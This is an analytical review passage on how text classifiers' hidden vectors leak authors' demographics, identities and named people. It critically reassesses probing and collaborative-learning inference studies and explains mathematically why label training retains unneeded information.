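The probes recovered all three attributes from the mention classifier. Their margin over 50% accuracy was 63% of the margin achieved by direct training for race, 57% for gender and 64% for age. The sentiment classifier leaked less about race than the mention classifier, although both used tweets from the same corpus, so the amount of leakage depends on the label as well as the texts.

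The probe on DeepMoji, the network trained to predict emojis, predicted gender and age about as well as direct training did, or slightly better. This is the most practical of the results because developers use DeepMoji as a ready-made encoder for sentiment and sarcasm. But it is weaker evidence of incidental learning than the balanced experiments, because some of what the probe found may have been useful for predicting emojis. Elazar and Goldberg note that the use of some emojis is highly correlated with demographic traits, and nobody had balanced DeepMoji's 1.2 billion training tweets by race, gender or age.

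### What the race label measures

Race leaked the most in these experiments, but the corpus's creators had predicted each author's race from their location and the words in the tweets, without asking them. Elazar and Goldberg used two of the resulting categories, African-American English and Standard American English, as stand-ins for non-Hispanic Black and non-Hispanic White authors, and kept only tweets with a predicted probability above 80%.

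A label that partly depends on wording is bound to be easy to predict from wording, which is why Elazar and Goldberg call their data "an extreme case". The probe directly shows that the vectors retain information about dialect, which is only an imperfect guide to an author's race. If the label were correct for 90% of authors, and the probe matched it equally often whether or not it was correct, the probe on the sentiment classifier would be right about the author's actual race $0.9 \times 0.645 + 0.1 \times 0.355 = 61.6\%$ of the time. The filter also removed tweets in mixed or ambiguous styles, which many people write and which would have been harder to classify.

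The leak can still do harm. A company that wanted to treat Black users differently could do so by dialect, though it would also misclassify White users who write in a similar way. But the figures of 64.5% and 71.5% do not measure how accurately a probe can identify an author's race.

Elazar and Goldberg also looked at which tweets revealed their author's race even when the encoders had been trained to hide it. Probes could recover race from these encoders only slightly better than chance overall. But at least nine of ten probes agreed on 946 of 10,000 tweets, and they were right about 776 of those, or 82%. Probes that do poorly on average can evidently be fairly reliable for a minority of tweets. Some of these tweets differ from standard English in spelling or grammar, such as "Naw im cool" and "Going over Bae house". Others are in standard English and reveal more by their subject, such as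 "I want to be tan again".

### Probes on new samples

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, examined what the gender and age probes had actually learned. A probe exploits any correlation between the vectors and the attribute, and the paper divides such correlations into three kinds:

- **Prevalent** correlations hold in most settings. Someone who writes "as a mother" is usually a woman, whatever the subject.
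- **Sample-specific** correlations hold within one source of texts. The word "bling" might suggest one age group in reviews of accessories and a different one in reviews of films.
- **Accidental** correlations arise by luck in a finite data set and have nothing to do with the attribute.

The distinction matters for privacy because it determines whose private information is exposed. A probe that relies on prevalent correlations would work on almost anybody's texts, including those of people it has no labelled examples for. To use sample-specific correlations, an observer needs labelled examples from the same source as the texts being probed, and accidental correlations don't help with new texts.

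Barrett and colleagues trained the mention classifier again on the PAN16 tweets, using the original code, and trained gender and age probes on its vectors. They first tested the probes on 10,000 tweets from the same corpus, by authors absent from the training data. Then, without retraining the probes, they tested them on texts from other sources, including a new set of 49,600 tweets by 100 authors, whose gender they had determined in the same way as the compilers of PAN16. Every test set was balanced for the attribute being predicted, so guessing would score 50%.

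| Test texts | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| PAN16 tweets, new authors | 56.8% | 67.9% |
| PAN16 tweets, attribute shuffled | 49.5% | 50.1% |
| New tweets by 100 authors | 50.9% | not tested |
| Crowdflower tweets | 51.6% | not tested |
| Blogs | 50.9% | 50.6% |
| Hotel reviews | 50.4% | 51.0% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The probes worked on new authors within PAN16 but almost nowhere else. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the probes had relied on correlations specific to that sample, and that the leakage would not affect decisions about new texts. Few of the words and phrases that the probes seemed to depend on had an obvious connection with gender or age. Twenty-eight volunteers rated the ten tweets for which the probes had predicted the author's gender most confidently, and could not reliably tell whether a man or a woman had written them.

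The gender result casts serious doubt on generalising from the 2018 figure. A probe that detects how men and women usually write on Twitter should do better than 50.9% on tweets collected in the same way. The evidence on age is more limited because neither of the two new Twitter sets had age labels, so nobody tested the age probe on tweets from another source. It failed on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media, but these differ from tweets in length, style and subject.

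Barrett and colleagues did not retest race. Elazar and Goldberg had already made a partial check by applying a race probe to another 166,000 tweets that they had not used in training. It scored 59.7%, compared with 56.0% on the original 10,000. Both figures are lower than in the main experiment because the encoder in this test had been trained to hide race, but they show no sign of a correlation confined to the first sample. However, the new tweets came from the same corpus, and their race labels were produced by the same method. It is still unknown whether the probe would work on tweets from elsewhere, or on authors who had stated their own race.

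The control with shuffled labels is weaker evidence than it seems. Barrett and colleagues randomly reassigned the gender and age labels, so that any remaining correlation with them would be accidental, and took scores of about 50% as a sign that their models were not too flexible. But the shuffled data appear in the paper only as a test set, and any probe, however flexible, will score about 50% on random labels it had no chance to learn. A proper control task would have used random labels in training as well.

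The better evidence against purely accidental correlations is that the probes succeeded on new authors from PAN16. A correlation that exists only by luck in the training tweets should disappear in other people's tweets. So "sample-specific" seems a more accurate description than "accidental", although Barrett and colleagues use both terms. Even this is a little uncertain, because PAN16 supplied about 370 training tweets per user, so the 10,000 held-out tweets may have come from only about 30 people. A few people whose writing happened to suit the probe could shift the average by several points. The age results were also unstable. When the researchers trained ten age probes on different random halves of the training data, the probes beat chance by an average of 14.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5.

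### What failure to transfer shows

A probe can fail on new texts even if their vectors contain information about the attribute, because the rule for extracting it may be different. Suppose an encoder records whether a text contains "bling", and the word is typical of younger people in accessory reviews but of older people in film reviews. A probe trained on accessory reviews would do worse than chance on film reviews, because it would associate "bling" with younger people. A new probe trained on the film reviews would do well.

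Barrett and colleagues did not train new probes on the blogs, hotel reviews or new tweets, so they did not directly test whether the mention classifier's vectors contain information about gender and age in those texts. One odd result hints that the vectors may. On blogs, a probe trained on an encoder that was supposed to hide age scored 55.1%, while the probe for the ordinary encoder scored only 50.6%.

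The practical risk therefore depends on what labelled data an observer can get. Suppose a service receives vectors from millions of users, 5% of whom have entered their date of birth. Its operator can train a probe on those users and use it to predict the ages of the other 95%. Sample-specific correlations are good enough here because all the texts come from the same service, so this case is closer to the test on new PAN16 authors than to the test on hotel reviews. An outsider who obtains vectors from an unfamiliar service but has labelled examples only from Twitter would have to apply a probe to a different kind of text from the one it was trained on, as in the tests where probes failed.

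The experiments also do not show whether the classifier uses the attribute. Barrett and colleagues inferred from the probes' failure that the model's decisions on new texts would be free of demographic bias, but the model makes those decisions without the probe. The final layers of a mention classifier could depend on a feature that correlates with gender in every sample, even if a probe trained on PAN16 relied on other features.

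### Authors in both the training and the test data

Neither of the 2018 papers describes any attempt to keep each author's texts entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Coavoux and colleagues randomly split both their reviews and their blog posts, and a single blog author is likely to have written many posts. The overlap in authors is probably greatest in Elazar and Goldberg's PAN16 data. The 160,000 training tweets came from 436 users, so nearly everyone with tweets in the test set probably had hundreds of others in the training set.

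A probe needs to recognise only a few people for this to matter. Let $g$ be its accuracy on texts by unfamiliar authors, and let $r$ be the share of familiar authors' texts from which it can recognise the author, whose gender it already has from the training labels. Its accuracy on familiar authors is then

$$r + (1 - r)\,g.$$

If the probe's accuracy $g$ on tweets whose author it doesn't recognise is 55%, and it recognises the author of one tweet in ten, its score rises to $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.55 = 59.5\%$, close to what the gender and age probes scored in 2018. The same score can therefore come from a moderate amount of information about gender, or from a small amount combined with recognising a few authors.

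The PAN16 test on new authors helps to separate these explanations. Gender recovery was 56.8% for new authors, compared with 60.1% in the original experiment, so recognition could account for some of the earlier figure, but not all of it. Age recovery rose from 59.4% to 67.9%. Testing on new authors should not make a probe more accurate, so the rise is probably due to the small number of people in the test.

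The race experiment has less of this problem. Its corpus contained 2.8 million users, so a random sample of 166,000 tweets would include far fewer than one tweet per user on average. The researchers kept only tweets that met their conditions, which made the overlap higher than in a random sample, but it is very unlikely to have come close to the overlap in PAN16.

The size of the effect varies a great deal between data sets. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) measured it for a program that detects signs of anxiety in social media posts. The program scored about 90% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with a random split, and 89.3% when no author appeared in both the training and test data. The 0.7-point difference is small for a program that scores this high, but it would have been most of the largest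 gender gain in the Trustpilot reviews. The figure doesn't carry over directly to gender, because an author's anxiety, unlike their gender, may change from post to post.

Recognising people also overlaps with detecting groups more than the formula suggests. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) gave an authorship classifier texts by users who were absent from its training data, so every answer had to be wrong. The wrong answers tended to name people who shared demographic traits with the real author, such as generation. A probe that had learned only its training authors' individual styles might therefore predict a new author's group somewhat better than chance, because the new author's writing will often resemble that of a training author in the same group.

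### Later tests on unfamiliar people

More recent experiments are often stricter about keeping the same people out of both the training and test data, but most don't test text classifiers trained on a single label. Meisenbacher and colleagues probed such a classifier in 2026, but for the author's identity rather than gender, age or race.

One earlier study of a classifier used the gender of the person a text describes. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, adapted the pretrained model RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies. Their measure, compression, rises as gender becomes easier to extract from the model's vectors. It was 10.12 before training on occupations and 4.12 afterwards, below the 5.61 for a network with random weights. The researchers also equalised the numbers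 of men and women in each occupation in two ways. Discarding training biographies of the more common gender hardly changed compression (3.57), but repeating biographies of the rarer gender raised it to 8.52. When they instead removed names and words such as "she" from the training biographies, compression was 1.70. So gender could still be extracted from both classifiers trained on balanced data, even though it could no longer help to predict the occupation. But biographies state a person's gender in almost every sentence, so extracting it is much easier than guessing the gender of a tweet's author.

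The study by Liu and colleagues tested for race in hospital records, which avoid two weaknesses of the Twitter data. The race labels came from an administrative field, not from the wording of the notes, and no patient appeared in both the training and the test data. The race is again that of the person described, not the author, and the system writes summaries instead of assigning labels. After ordinary training, with no attempt to hide race, a linear probe on the last token's vector identified the recorded category for 23.0% of 2,500 test cases (95% confidence interval 21.4% to 24.7%). Chance was 20%, so the leak was real but small. Probes on the averaged token vectors scored about 32% even before this training. A classifier trained on clinicians' summaries scored 29.8%, so race evidently correlates with what doctors record about their patients.

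Work on the chatbots' hidden layers at first produced much higher accuracies. A 2024 experiment trained linear probes to detect a user's age, gender, education and social class from the hidden states of Llama-2-Chat, and reported accuracies of up to 98%. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the evaluation with simple classifiers given only the words of the conversations, which also scored between 92% and 98%. The conversations were synthetic, and the language models playing users with a given trait had put such obvious cues into their messages that the trait could be detected without the hidden layers. The chatbot might still form an internal representation of its user, but the high scores are not evidence that it does, and they are very weak evidence of how much real people's writing would reveal.

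Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used conversations with real people who had reported their own demographic details. One data set had 8,011 conversations by 1,500 people from 75 countries, and the other had 26,521 conversations by 1,220 people in India and the US. The researchers probed every layer of two chatbots, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and tested each probe only on people absent from its training data. The probes generally beat both random and majority guessing in some later layers, but only narrowly. With two equally common groups, the best scores were around 70 on macro F1, which gives each group equal weight and would be about 50 for guessing. The highest scores were for English proficiency, not gender or age.

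The conversations may not have contained much more information about the users' traits. Neplenbroek and colleagues also gave the text of the first data set to Kimi K2.6, a far larger model, and asked it to name the user's traits. It identified gender correctly in 58.6% of conversations, compared with 49.8% for always guessing the most common gender. On age, it did slightly worse than always guessing the most common age group.

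Topic preferences in their data are also a plausible source of sample-specific correlations. When people chose their own subjects, younger users talked more about looking for a job, older users more about elections, and women more about recipes and travel. A probe could use these preferences to do well on new users of the same chatbot, but it might fail on a service where everybody writes about a delayed parcel.

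## Experiments on author identity and people named in the text

Identifying a text's author singles out one person, while millions of people share that author's gender or age band. Song and Shmatikov found that probes on two text classifiers could often pick out the author of a text from about 150 people. Coavoux and colleagues tested whether a topic classifier's vectors could be used to detect the people named in news articles, which is the closest test to recovering somebody's contacts.

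### Naming the author from a list

Song and Shmatikov trained two convolutional networks, one to predict the score of a Yelp review, from 1 to 5, and the other to predict the age of a tweet's author. The Yelp data contained about 39,000 reviews by 137 people, and the Twitter data contained about 46,000 of the PAN16 tweets, by 151 people. Each classifier trained on 80% of its texts. The probe, an MLP with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, received the values of the classifier's last fully connected layer. This layer is closest to the label, so it should be the most specialised for the task.

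| Classifier | Label: majority | Label: classifier | Author: majority | Author: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp review score | 42.6% | 57.8% | 15.9% | 33.1% |
| Twitter age | 45.2% | 76.2% | 6.9% | 38.5% |

The majority baseline for Yelp is high because it always names the same person, who wrote 15.9% of the reviews. Even if the probe correctly attributed all of that person's reviews, it must also have correctly attributed about a fifth of the reviews by the other 136 people, or at least 17.2% of the whole set. The same calculation for Twitter gives about a third.

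These results apply only to authors in the probe's training data, because a probe can't name anyone else. That data was half the size of the classifier's, with more than 100 labelled texts per author on average. An email service that removed usernames from its old vectors but kept them on recent ones would be well placed to restore the missing names.

Song and Shmatikov compared the probe only with guessing, not with a probe on an untrained encoder, so the results don't show how much of the information came from learning to predict scores or ages.

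### Whether the classifiers needed the author's identity

Song and Shmatikov define overlearning as learning attributes that do not correlate with the objective. The Twitter experiment doesn't really fit this definition, because the corpus gives each author a single age band, as Rangel, Rosso and colleagues (2016) describe in *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016*. A classifier that recognises the author of a tweet can therefore predict the age band perfectly, provided the author was in its training data.

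There is some reason to suspect that Song and Shmatikov's Twitter classifier recognised individual authors. Rangel and colleagues ran a competition in which programs trained on the PAN16 tweets and then predicted the ages of people outside the training data from other kinds of social media posts. The best entry for English got 38.8% of the ages right. Song and Shmatikov's classifier scored 76.2% on single tweets by people whose tweets were in its training data. The change of source must account for some of the gap, and the two tests used different sets of authors, but recognising individuals would also produce a gap like this.

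The probe recovered more than age. An observer who knew only the true age band would do best to name the most prolific author in that band. There are five bands, and no author wrote more than 6.93% of the tweets, so this strategy would succeed at most $5 \times 6.93 = 34.7\%$ of the time. The probe scored 38.5%. The real limit is probably much lower than 34.7%, because a 6.93% share would be about 3,200 tweets, and Rangel and colleagues supplied at most 1,000 per person. With 1,000 tweets each, the five most prolific authors would account for only 11% of the data.

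To show that identity and label were nearly unrelated, Song and Shmatikov report Cramér's V. For $n$ texts in a table with $r$ rows and $c$ columns,

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2/n}{\min(r-1,\,c-1)}},$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts depart from what independence would predict. They give 0.134 for age and authorship on Twitter. This can't be the usual statistic, because $V$ equals exactly 1 whenever one variable determines the other, and here the author determines the age.

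The figure for Yelp, 0.033, is also a little strange. Chance alone raises $V$ in a table with many cells. With 137 authors, five scores and 39,000 reviews, $V$ should be around 0.06 even if the authors had assigned scores at random. The lower figure could come from a version of the statistic that corrects for this bias, or from a mistake.

Fortunately, the conclusion about Yelp does not depend on the exact value. If the most prolific author wrote a share $p$ of the reviews, someone who knew only a review's score could name its author with a probability of at most

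$$p + 2V\sqrt{p} = 0.159 + 2 \times 0.033 \times \sqrt{0.159} \approx 18.5\%.$$

The 2 is the square root of the four degrees of freedom in a five-point score. This limit would reach the probe's 33.1% only if $V$ were about 0.22, more than six times the reported value. So the Yelp vectors very probably contain information about authorship beyond the score.

A low Cramér's V between author and score still doesn't prove that the classifier had no use for the author's identity, because the measure ignores the text. Suppose two reviewers each give three stars half the time and five stars half the time, but "good" means three stars from one and five from the other. Authorship and score are then uncorrelated, but a classifier that recognised the reviewer could predict the score from "good" more accurately. To rule this out, a researcher would have to check whether adding the author's identity to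 the text improves the predicted scores.

The probe may also have identified authors by the content of their reviews rather than their writing style. People review restaurants near their homes, so a vector that retained traces of a city or a favourite cuisine would narrow down the list of authors. Those clues might not help identify the same people's emails.

### Re-purposing a trained classifier

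Song and Shmatikov also tried converting the classifiers into author detectors. They kept the trained convolutional layers, replaced the later layers with randomly initialized ones, and trained the result to predict authorship on a small set of new texts. For comparison, they trained a network from scratch on the same texts. The table shows the converted classifier's advantage over this network in percentage points, by the size of the new set relative to the original data.

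| Data set | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 13.0 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 9.6 | 7.3 |
| Yelp | 5.6 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

The Twitter advantage shrinks steadily as the new set grows, as expected if the earlier training made up for a lack of data. The Yelp advantage falls from 8.5 points to 0.3, then rises to 2.1. Without error margins, it is hard to say more than that the earlier training usually helped.

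In practice, a company could delete the texts it collected for one purpose but keep the trained model, which would help it pursue another purpose. Song and Shmatikov point out that this complicates laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires a company to disclose why it collects data.

Re-purposing is weaker evidence than probing of what the classifiers had learned, because the encoder keeps changing during the new training. The gains may also have a simpler explanation. Two per cent of the Twitter data is about 900 tweets, or six per author, and the full vocabulary has over 80,000 words. A network starting from scratch has to learn to process English from those few tweets. A classifier previously trained on any label, even one unrelated to the authors, might have a similar advantage over it. Song and Shmatikov would have needed such a classifier as a control.

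### Properties revealed by shared training updates

Song and Shmatikov suggest that overlearning helps explain an earlier result about collaborative training, in which several participants train one model together. Each participant keeps their own texts and shares only updates, which are the changes that training on those texts makes to the model's numbers. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018), Melis, Song and colleagues studied what one participant could infer about another's texts from these updates.

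They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a random batch of texts with some property than to a random batch without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

- **Doctors' specialties.** The shared model predicted the scores of 17,938 health-related Yelp reviews. The attack inferred which of ten kinds of specialist a batch was about with almost perfect AUC.
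- **Review authors.** A second model predicted the scores of 16,207 reviews by ten prolific Yelp users. The attack detected an author's presence with an AUC above 0.95 even when that author had written only 30% of the batch. For some authors it remained nearly as successful with 30 participants.
- **Student reviews.** A third model judged the sentiment of 1,412 reviews by students in Belgium and the Netherlands. The AUC was 0.93 for the author's gender, 0.93 for whether the author came from Antwerp, and 0.99 for whether the review was truthful. When participants shared only 10% of each update, the figures were 0.90, 0.84 and 0.94.

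These numbers are far higher than the probes' accuracies, but the attack's task was easier. In the tests on specialties, half of the target's batches consisted entirely of reviews with the property in question, and a whole batch of reviews about cardiologists is much easier to detect than a single review.

The Yelp attacks did not require the model to have learned anything about doctors or authors. A text model stores a vector for each word, and a training step changes only the vectors of words that occur in the batch. The updates therefore reveal which words were used, even in the first training step, before the model has learned anything. In the specialty test, the most informative words included "pregnancy" for obstetricians and "knee" for orthopaedists, along with what look like the names of businesses or people, such as "SimonMed" and "Zedek".

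This makes the Yelp results poor evidence for incidental learning, although they show a serious privacy problem for shared training. The attack on the student reviews used the updates more generally, so learned features may have contributed, but word lists could have helped there too. The paper's experiments on photographs, which have no word vectors, fit Song and Shmatikov's explanation better. All of the attacks also concern training texts rather than new ones.

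### Names in news articles

Coavoux and colleagues tested for explicit information in two news collections, the AG corpus and English articles from the broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW). For each collection, they used a program to find people's names and kept only articles that mentioned at least one of the five most frequent names. This left 11,657 AG articles and 5,435 DW articles for training. They trained an LSTM to predict each article's topic, with four possible topics for AG and 20 for DW. The probe then predicted whether each article mentioned each of the five names.

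Accuracy is a bad measure for such answers. If a name occurs in 9% of articles, a probe that always answers "absent" is 91% accurate and has found nobody. Coavoux and colleagues used the F-score instead, which combines precision $P$ (the share of "present" answers that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of actual mentions that the probe finds):

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

They report privacy as $1 - F$, which was 33.7% for AG and 78.3% for DW. The probe's F-scores were therefore 66.3% and 21.7%.

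Coavoux and colleagues give no baseline for their F-scores on names. *Differentially Private Representation for NLP* gives one for AG, using the same prepared articles. Always choosing the more common answer for each name scores 50.7%, so the original probe scored about 16 points higher. With BERT as the encoder, a probe scored 76.8%. At least one person must appear in more than half of the articles, because otherwise the more common answer would always be "absent" and the baseline F-score would be zero. That is not typical of the people named in someone's email.

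The probe's F-score of 21.7% on DW doesn't by itself show that the probe learned anything from the vectors. Every article contains at least one of the five names, so a program that always answered "present" would have a recall of 100% and a precision of at least 20%, which gives an F-score of at least 33% when pooled over the names. The probe could still have made a few reliable detections while missing most mentions.

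*Differentially Private Representation for NLP* gives separate results for three of the less common AG names. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows how often a "present" answer was right.

| Share of articles with the name | Detected when present | Rejected when absent | "Present" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 82.0% | 96.7% | 85% |
| 10% | 47.2% | 99.4% | 90% |
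| 9% | 68.3% | 96.9% | 69% |

This is much more convincing than an average dominated by one famous person. A topic classifier built on BERT evidently reveals a good deal about who is in the news. It may reveal the story more than the name, since an article about a president usually also mentions the country and the capital.

### Names and topics

These experiments may not be examples of incidental learning. Topic accuracy on AG fell by 14.5 points when Coavoux and colleagues trained the encoder to hide the names, which led them to suspect that names correlate strongly with topics. A footballer's name, for example, is a good clue that an article is about sport, so keeping it helps a classifier predict the topic.

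They did not measure the correlation itself, and the BERT experiment suggests that it varies from name to name. The BERT classifier got the topic right for 82.7% of articles without the first name in the table, but only 63.9% of articles with it. Accuracy was also lower for articles containing the other two names, by 15.4 and 10.8 points. If these names almost always appeared in articles on a single topic, those articles should have been easier to classify.

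Neither paper reports how well a probe could do by guessing the names from the topic alone.

### Correspondents in email

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an email classifier's hidden representation reveals the user's correspondents, even though Coavoux and colleagues used that risk to motivate their work. The closest test, in *Privacy-Preserving Spam Filtering using Functional Encryption* (2020), tried to detect words in the email. The paper describes a spam filter whose first part processes encrypted email and passes a readable vector of 20 numbers to the rest. A second network trained on these vectors predicted with over 90% accuracy whether particular words were present. How informative this accuracy is depends on how common the words were, and some of them may have been useful for detecting spam.

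In *Recipient Profiling*, Bórquez, Keller and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict characteristics of a message's recipient from its text. This was feasible on several public data sets, and the models also worked on other data sets with some loss of accuracy. The recipient may never have agreed to anyone analysing the conversation. But the models were deliberately trained to predict these characteristics, so the study shows only that the text contains clues to them.

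*Sleeping Secrets* (2026) studies language models that had memorised emails from the energy company Enron. In a test on 757 pairs of names and email addresses, a three-round attack raised the share of recovered addresses from 27.0% to 77.7%. These addresses came from the models' training data, not from a new email.

The news results are a poor guide to how well a probe would detect correspondents in new emails, because researchers selected the articles to make the names common. Take the most frequent name in the table above, which the probe detected in 82.0% of the articles that contained it and wrongly reported in 3.3% of the others. If a user's doctor appeared in one email in a thousand and the probe had the same error rates, only about 2% of its "present" answers would be right:

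$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.820}{0.001 \times 0.820 + 0.999 \times 0.033} \approx 0.024.$$

An observer would do better with people the user writes to every day, or with a probe that made far fewer false reports.

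## Why training on the label does not remove unneeded information

Many of the probes in these experiments recovered information that was of little or no use for predicting the labels. The simplest explanation is that the text already contained this information and training did not remove it, because training penalises only wrong labels.

### The gradient at the hidden layer

Suppose the last part of the classifier is a single linear layer. With $K$ possible labels, it computes $K$ scores, called logits, as $z = Wh + b$, where the matrix $W$ has one row $w_k$ for each label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. For a text with the correct label $y$, the cross-entropy loss is

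$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative of $L$ with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k$, minus 1 if $k$ is the correct label. If $e_y$ is the vector with a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_h L = W^{\top}(p - e_y) = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_y.$$

This gradient is the direction in which moving $h$ raises the loss fastest. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights to move $h$ the opposite way. Since probabilities add up to 1, the entries of $p - e_y$ add up to zero, so only $K - 1$ of them can vary freely. The gradients at $h$ therefore span at most $K - 1$ dimensions for any number of texts.

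A spam classifier has two labels, so the gradient is always a multiple of the difference between the two rows of $W$:

$$\nabla_h L = p_{\text{wrong}}\,(w_{\text{wrong}} - w_{\text{right}}).$$

If $h$ contains 128 numbers, the loss directly pushes it along one direction and not along the 127 directions perpendicular to it. Two emails whose vectors differ only in those 127 directions get the same probability of being spam. The push also weakens as the classifier improves. When the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 99%, the gradient is a fiftieth of what it was at 50%.

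The other 127 directions can still change, because training changes the weights and $h$ moves only as a result. A change in an early layer passes through the rest of the encoder and can move $h$ in directions that do not directly lower the loss. The rows of $W$ also change, so the direction that affects the loss may be different by the end of training. If the final part of the classifier has its own hidden layer, that direction also varies from text to text. But the loss contains no term that would remove information from the other directions.

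### A worked example with two numbers

Replace the text with a pair of numbers $(u, v)$, each $+1$ or $-1$, independent and equally likely. The label is $u$, and $v$ is the private attribute. The encoder is linear and has two units:

$$h_1 = au + bv, \qquad h_2 = cu + dv.$$

The output layer reads only the first unit, and its weights never change. It gives the label $+1$ a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-h_1})$.

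Since $h_2$ has no effect on the loss, the gradient for $c$ and $d$ is exactly zero. They keep their random starting values however long training lasts. The first unit's weights do change. Its average loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + e^{-(a+b)}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + e^{-(a-b)}\right),$$

which falls as $a$ grows and, for any given $a$, is lowest when $b = 0$. For the first unit, $v$ is noise that makes half of the predictions less confident, so training reduces its weight. If the encoder starts with $a = 0.3$, $b = 0.5$, $c = 0.4$ and $d = -0.7$, then by the time $a$ has reached 4.989, $b$ has fallen to 0.008.

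So training does remove $v$ almost completely from the unit that determines the label. But a linear probe that receives both units can compute

$$v = \frac{a h_2 - c h_1}{ad - bc},$$

provided that $ad - bc$ is not zero, which is the condition for the encoder's matrix to be invertible. Random starting weights satisfy this condition with probability one. In the example, $ad - bc$ was $-0.41$ before training and is about $-3.5$ afterwards, so the probe recovers $v$ perfectly both times. The encoder never learned to detect $v$. It passed $v$ on through weights that training had no reason to change.

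### Trained output layers, nonlinear units and weight decay

In a real classifier the output layer also learns, so no unit is permanently out of its reach. Let $A$ be the encoder's matrix and let $r$ be the output layer's weights on the two units, so that the score for $+1$ is $r^{\top}Ax$. If the training steps are very small, a short calculation shows that

$$AA^{\top} - rr^{\top}$$

stays constant throughout training. Suppose the output weights start out small enough for this matrix to be positive definite, meaning that it stretches no direction by zero or a negative amount. Then $AA^{\top}$, which is the same matrix plus $rr^{\top}$, is also positive definite. The encoder stays invertible, and a linear probe can still recover $v$.

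If all the weights start very close to zero, the constant matrix is nearly zero too, and $AA^{\top}$ ends up close to $rr^{\top}$, which has only one direction. Both units then mostly carry $u$, and only a small trace of $v$ remains. Researchers call these two extremes lazy and rich training. In the lazy regime, according to *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026), the internal features barely change, and the network essentially inherits its hidden representation from the random initial weights. In the rich regime, training reorganises the hidden units around the data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the same finite network can train in either regime, and that scaling down its output pushes it towards the rich one. A classifier built on a pretrained model starts from weights that already respond to many features of language, so the representation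 it inherits is far from random.

Nonlinear units can destroy information. A common type, the ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. If the second unit computed $\max(0,\, 0.7u - 0.4v)$, it would output 0.3 or 1.1 when $u$ is $+1$, depending on $v$, but zero whenever $u$ is $-1$. Its output would therefore carry no information about $v$ for half of the inputs. But this loss occurs only because of the weights the unit happens to have, and another unit with different weights might preserve $v$ for those inputs.

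Training can also weaken a feature indirectly if that feature interferes with others. *Hidden, not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studied an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, in which 16 features shared four hidden numbers. Training only 15 of the outputs could weaken the sixteenth feature's contribution to the hidden numbers, even though its own output had no loss. This resembles the decline of $b$ in the worked example, because the sixteenth feature interfered with the outputs still being trained. Also penalising that feature's own output and letting the encoder adapt reduced a linear probe's AUC from 0.867 to 0.511, close to guessing, though more flexible predictors could still detect some of the information. A classifier with 128 hidden numbers and a single binary label probably has less interference, because it has plenty of room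 to represent unneeded features without affecting its prediction of the label.

Weight decay, a widely used form of regularisation, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In the original version of the worked example, it is the only thing that affects $c$ and $d$, so it eventually drives them towards zero, though this can be slow. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0001, each step shrinks the weights by one part in 100,000, so after 100,000 steps they are still 37% of their original size. A probe can also compensate for a smaller signal by using a larger weight, so the private attribute becomes unrecoverable only when noise or rounding obscures the remaining signal.

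### Sufficient and minimal representations

Information theory offers a more general way to describe what training on the label leaves out. In the terms that Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, use, a representation is sufficient if it preserves everything the input reveals about the label:

$$I(h; y) = I(x; y).$$

A sufficient representation is minimal if it has the least mutual information with the input, $I(h; x)$, of all sufficient representations. In the worked example, the input contains two bits and the label contains one. The pair $(h_1, h_2)$ is sufficient but not minimal, because it preserves both bits. A representation of $u$ alone would be both sufficient and minimal.

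Cross-entropy training rewards sufficiency, since a classifier can't predict the label well from a vector that has lost the evidence for it. It doesn't reward minimality. A procedure that did would need an additional term, as in the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999. It minimises

$$H(y \mid h) + \beta\, I(h; x),$$

where the first term is the remaining uncertainty about the label and $\beta$ sets the price of each bit that the representation keeps about the input. Ordinary training sets $\beta$ to exactly zero, and all sufficient representations then tie for first place, including one that copies the whole email. Even a tiny positive $\beta$ would break the tie in favour of the minimal ones.

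Achille and Soatto derive a limit on how much a representation can reveal about a nuisance, which is their term for anything that affects the input but is independent of the label. If $n$ is a nuisance and $h$ is sufficient, then

$$I(h; n) \leq I(h; x) - I(x; y).$$

Since $h$ depends on $n$ and $y$ only through the input $x$, it can't contain more information about them than about $x$, so $I(h; x) \geq I(h; n, y)$. The right-hand side equals $I(h; n) + I(h; y \mid n)$. Because $n$ and $y$ are independent, knowing $n$ can't reduce the information $h$ gives about $y$, so the second term is at least $I(h; y)$, which equals $I(x; y)$ by sufficiency. Rearranging gives the bound $I(h; n) \leq I(h; x) - I(x; y)$.

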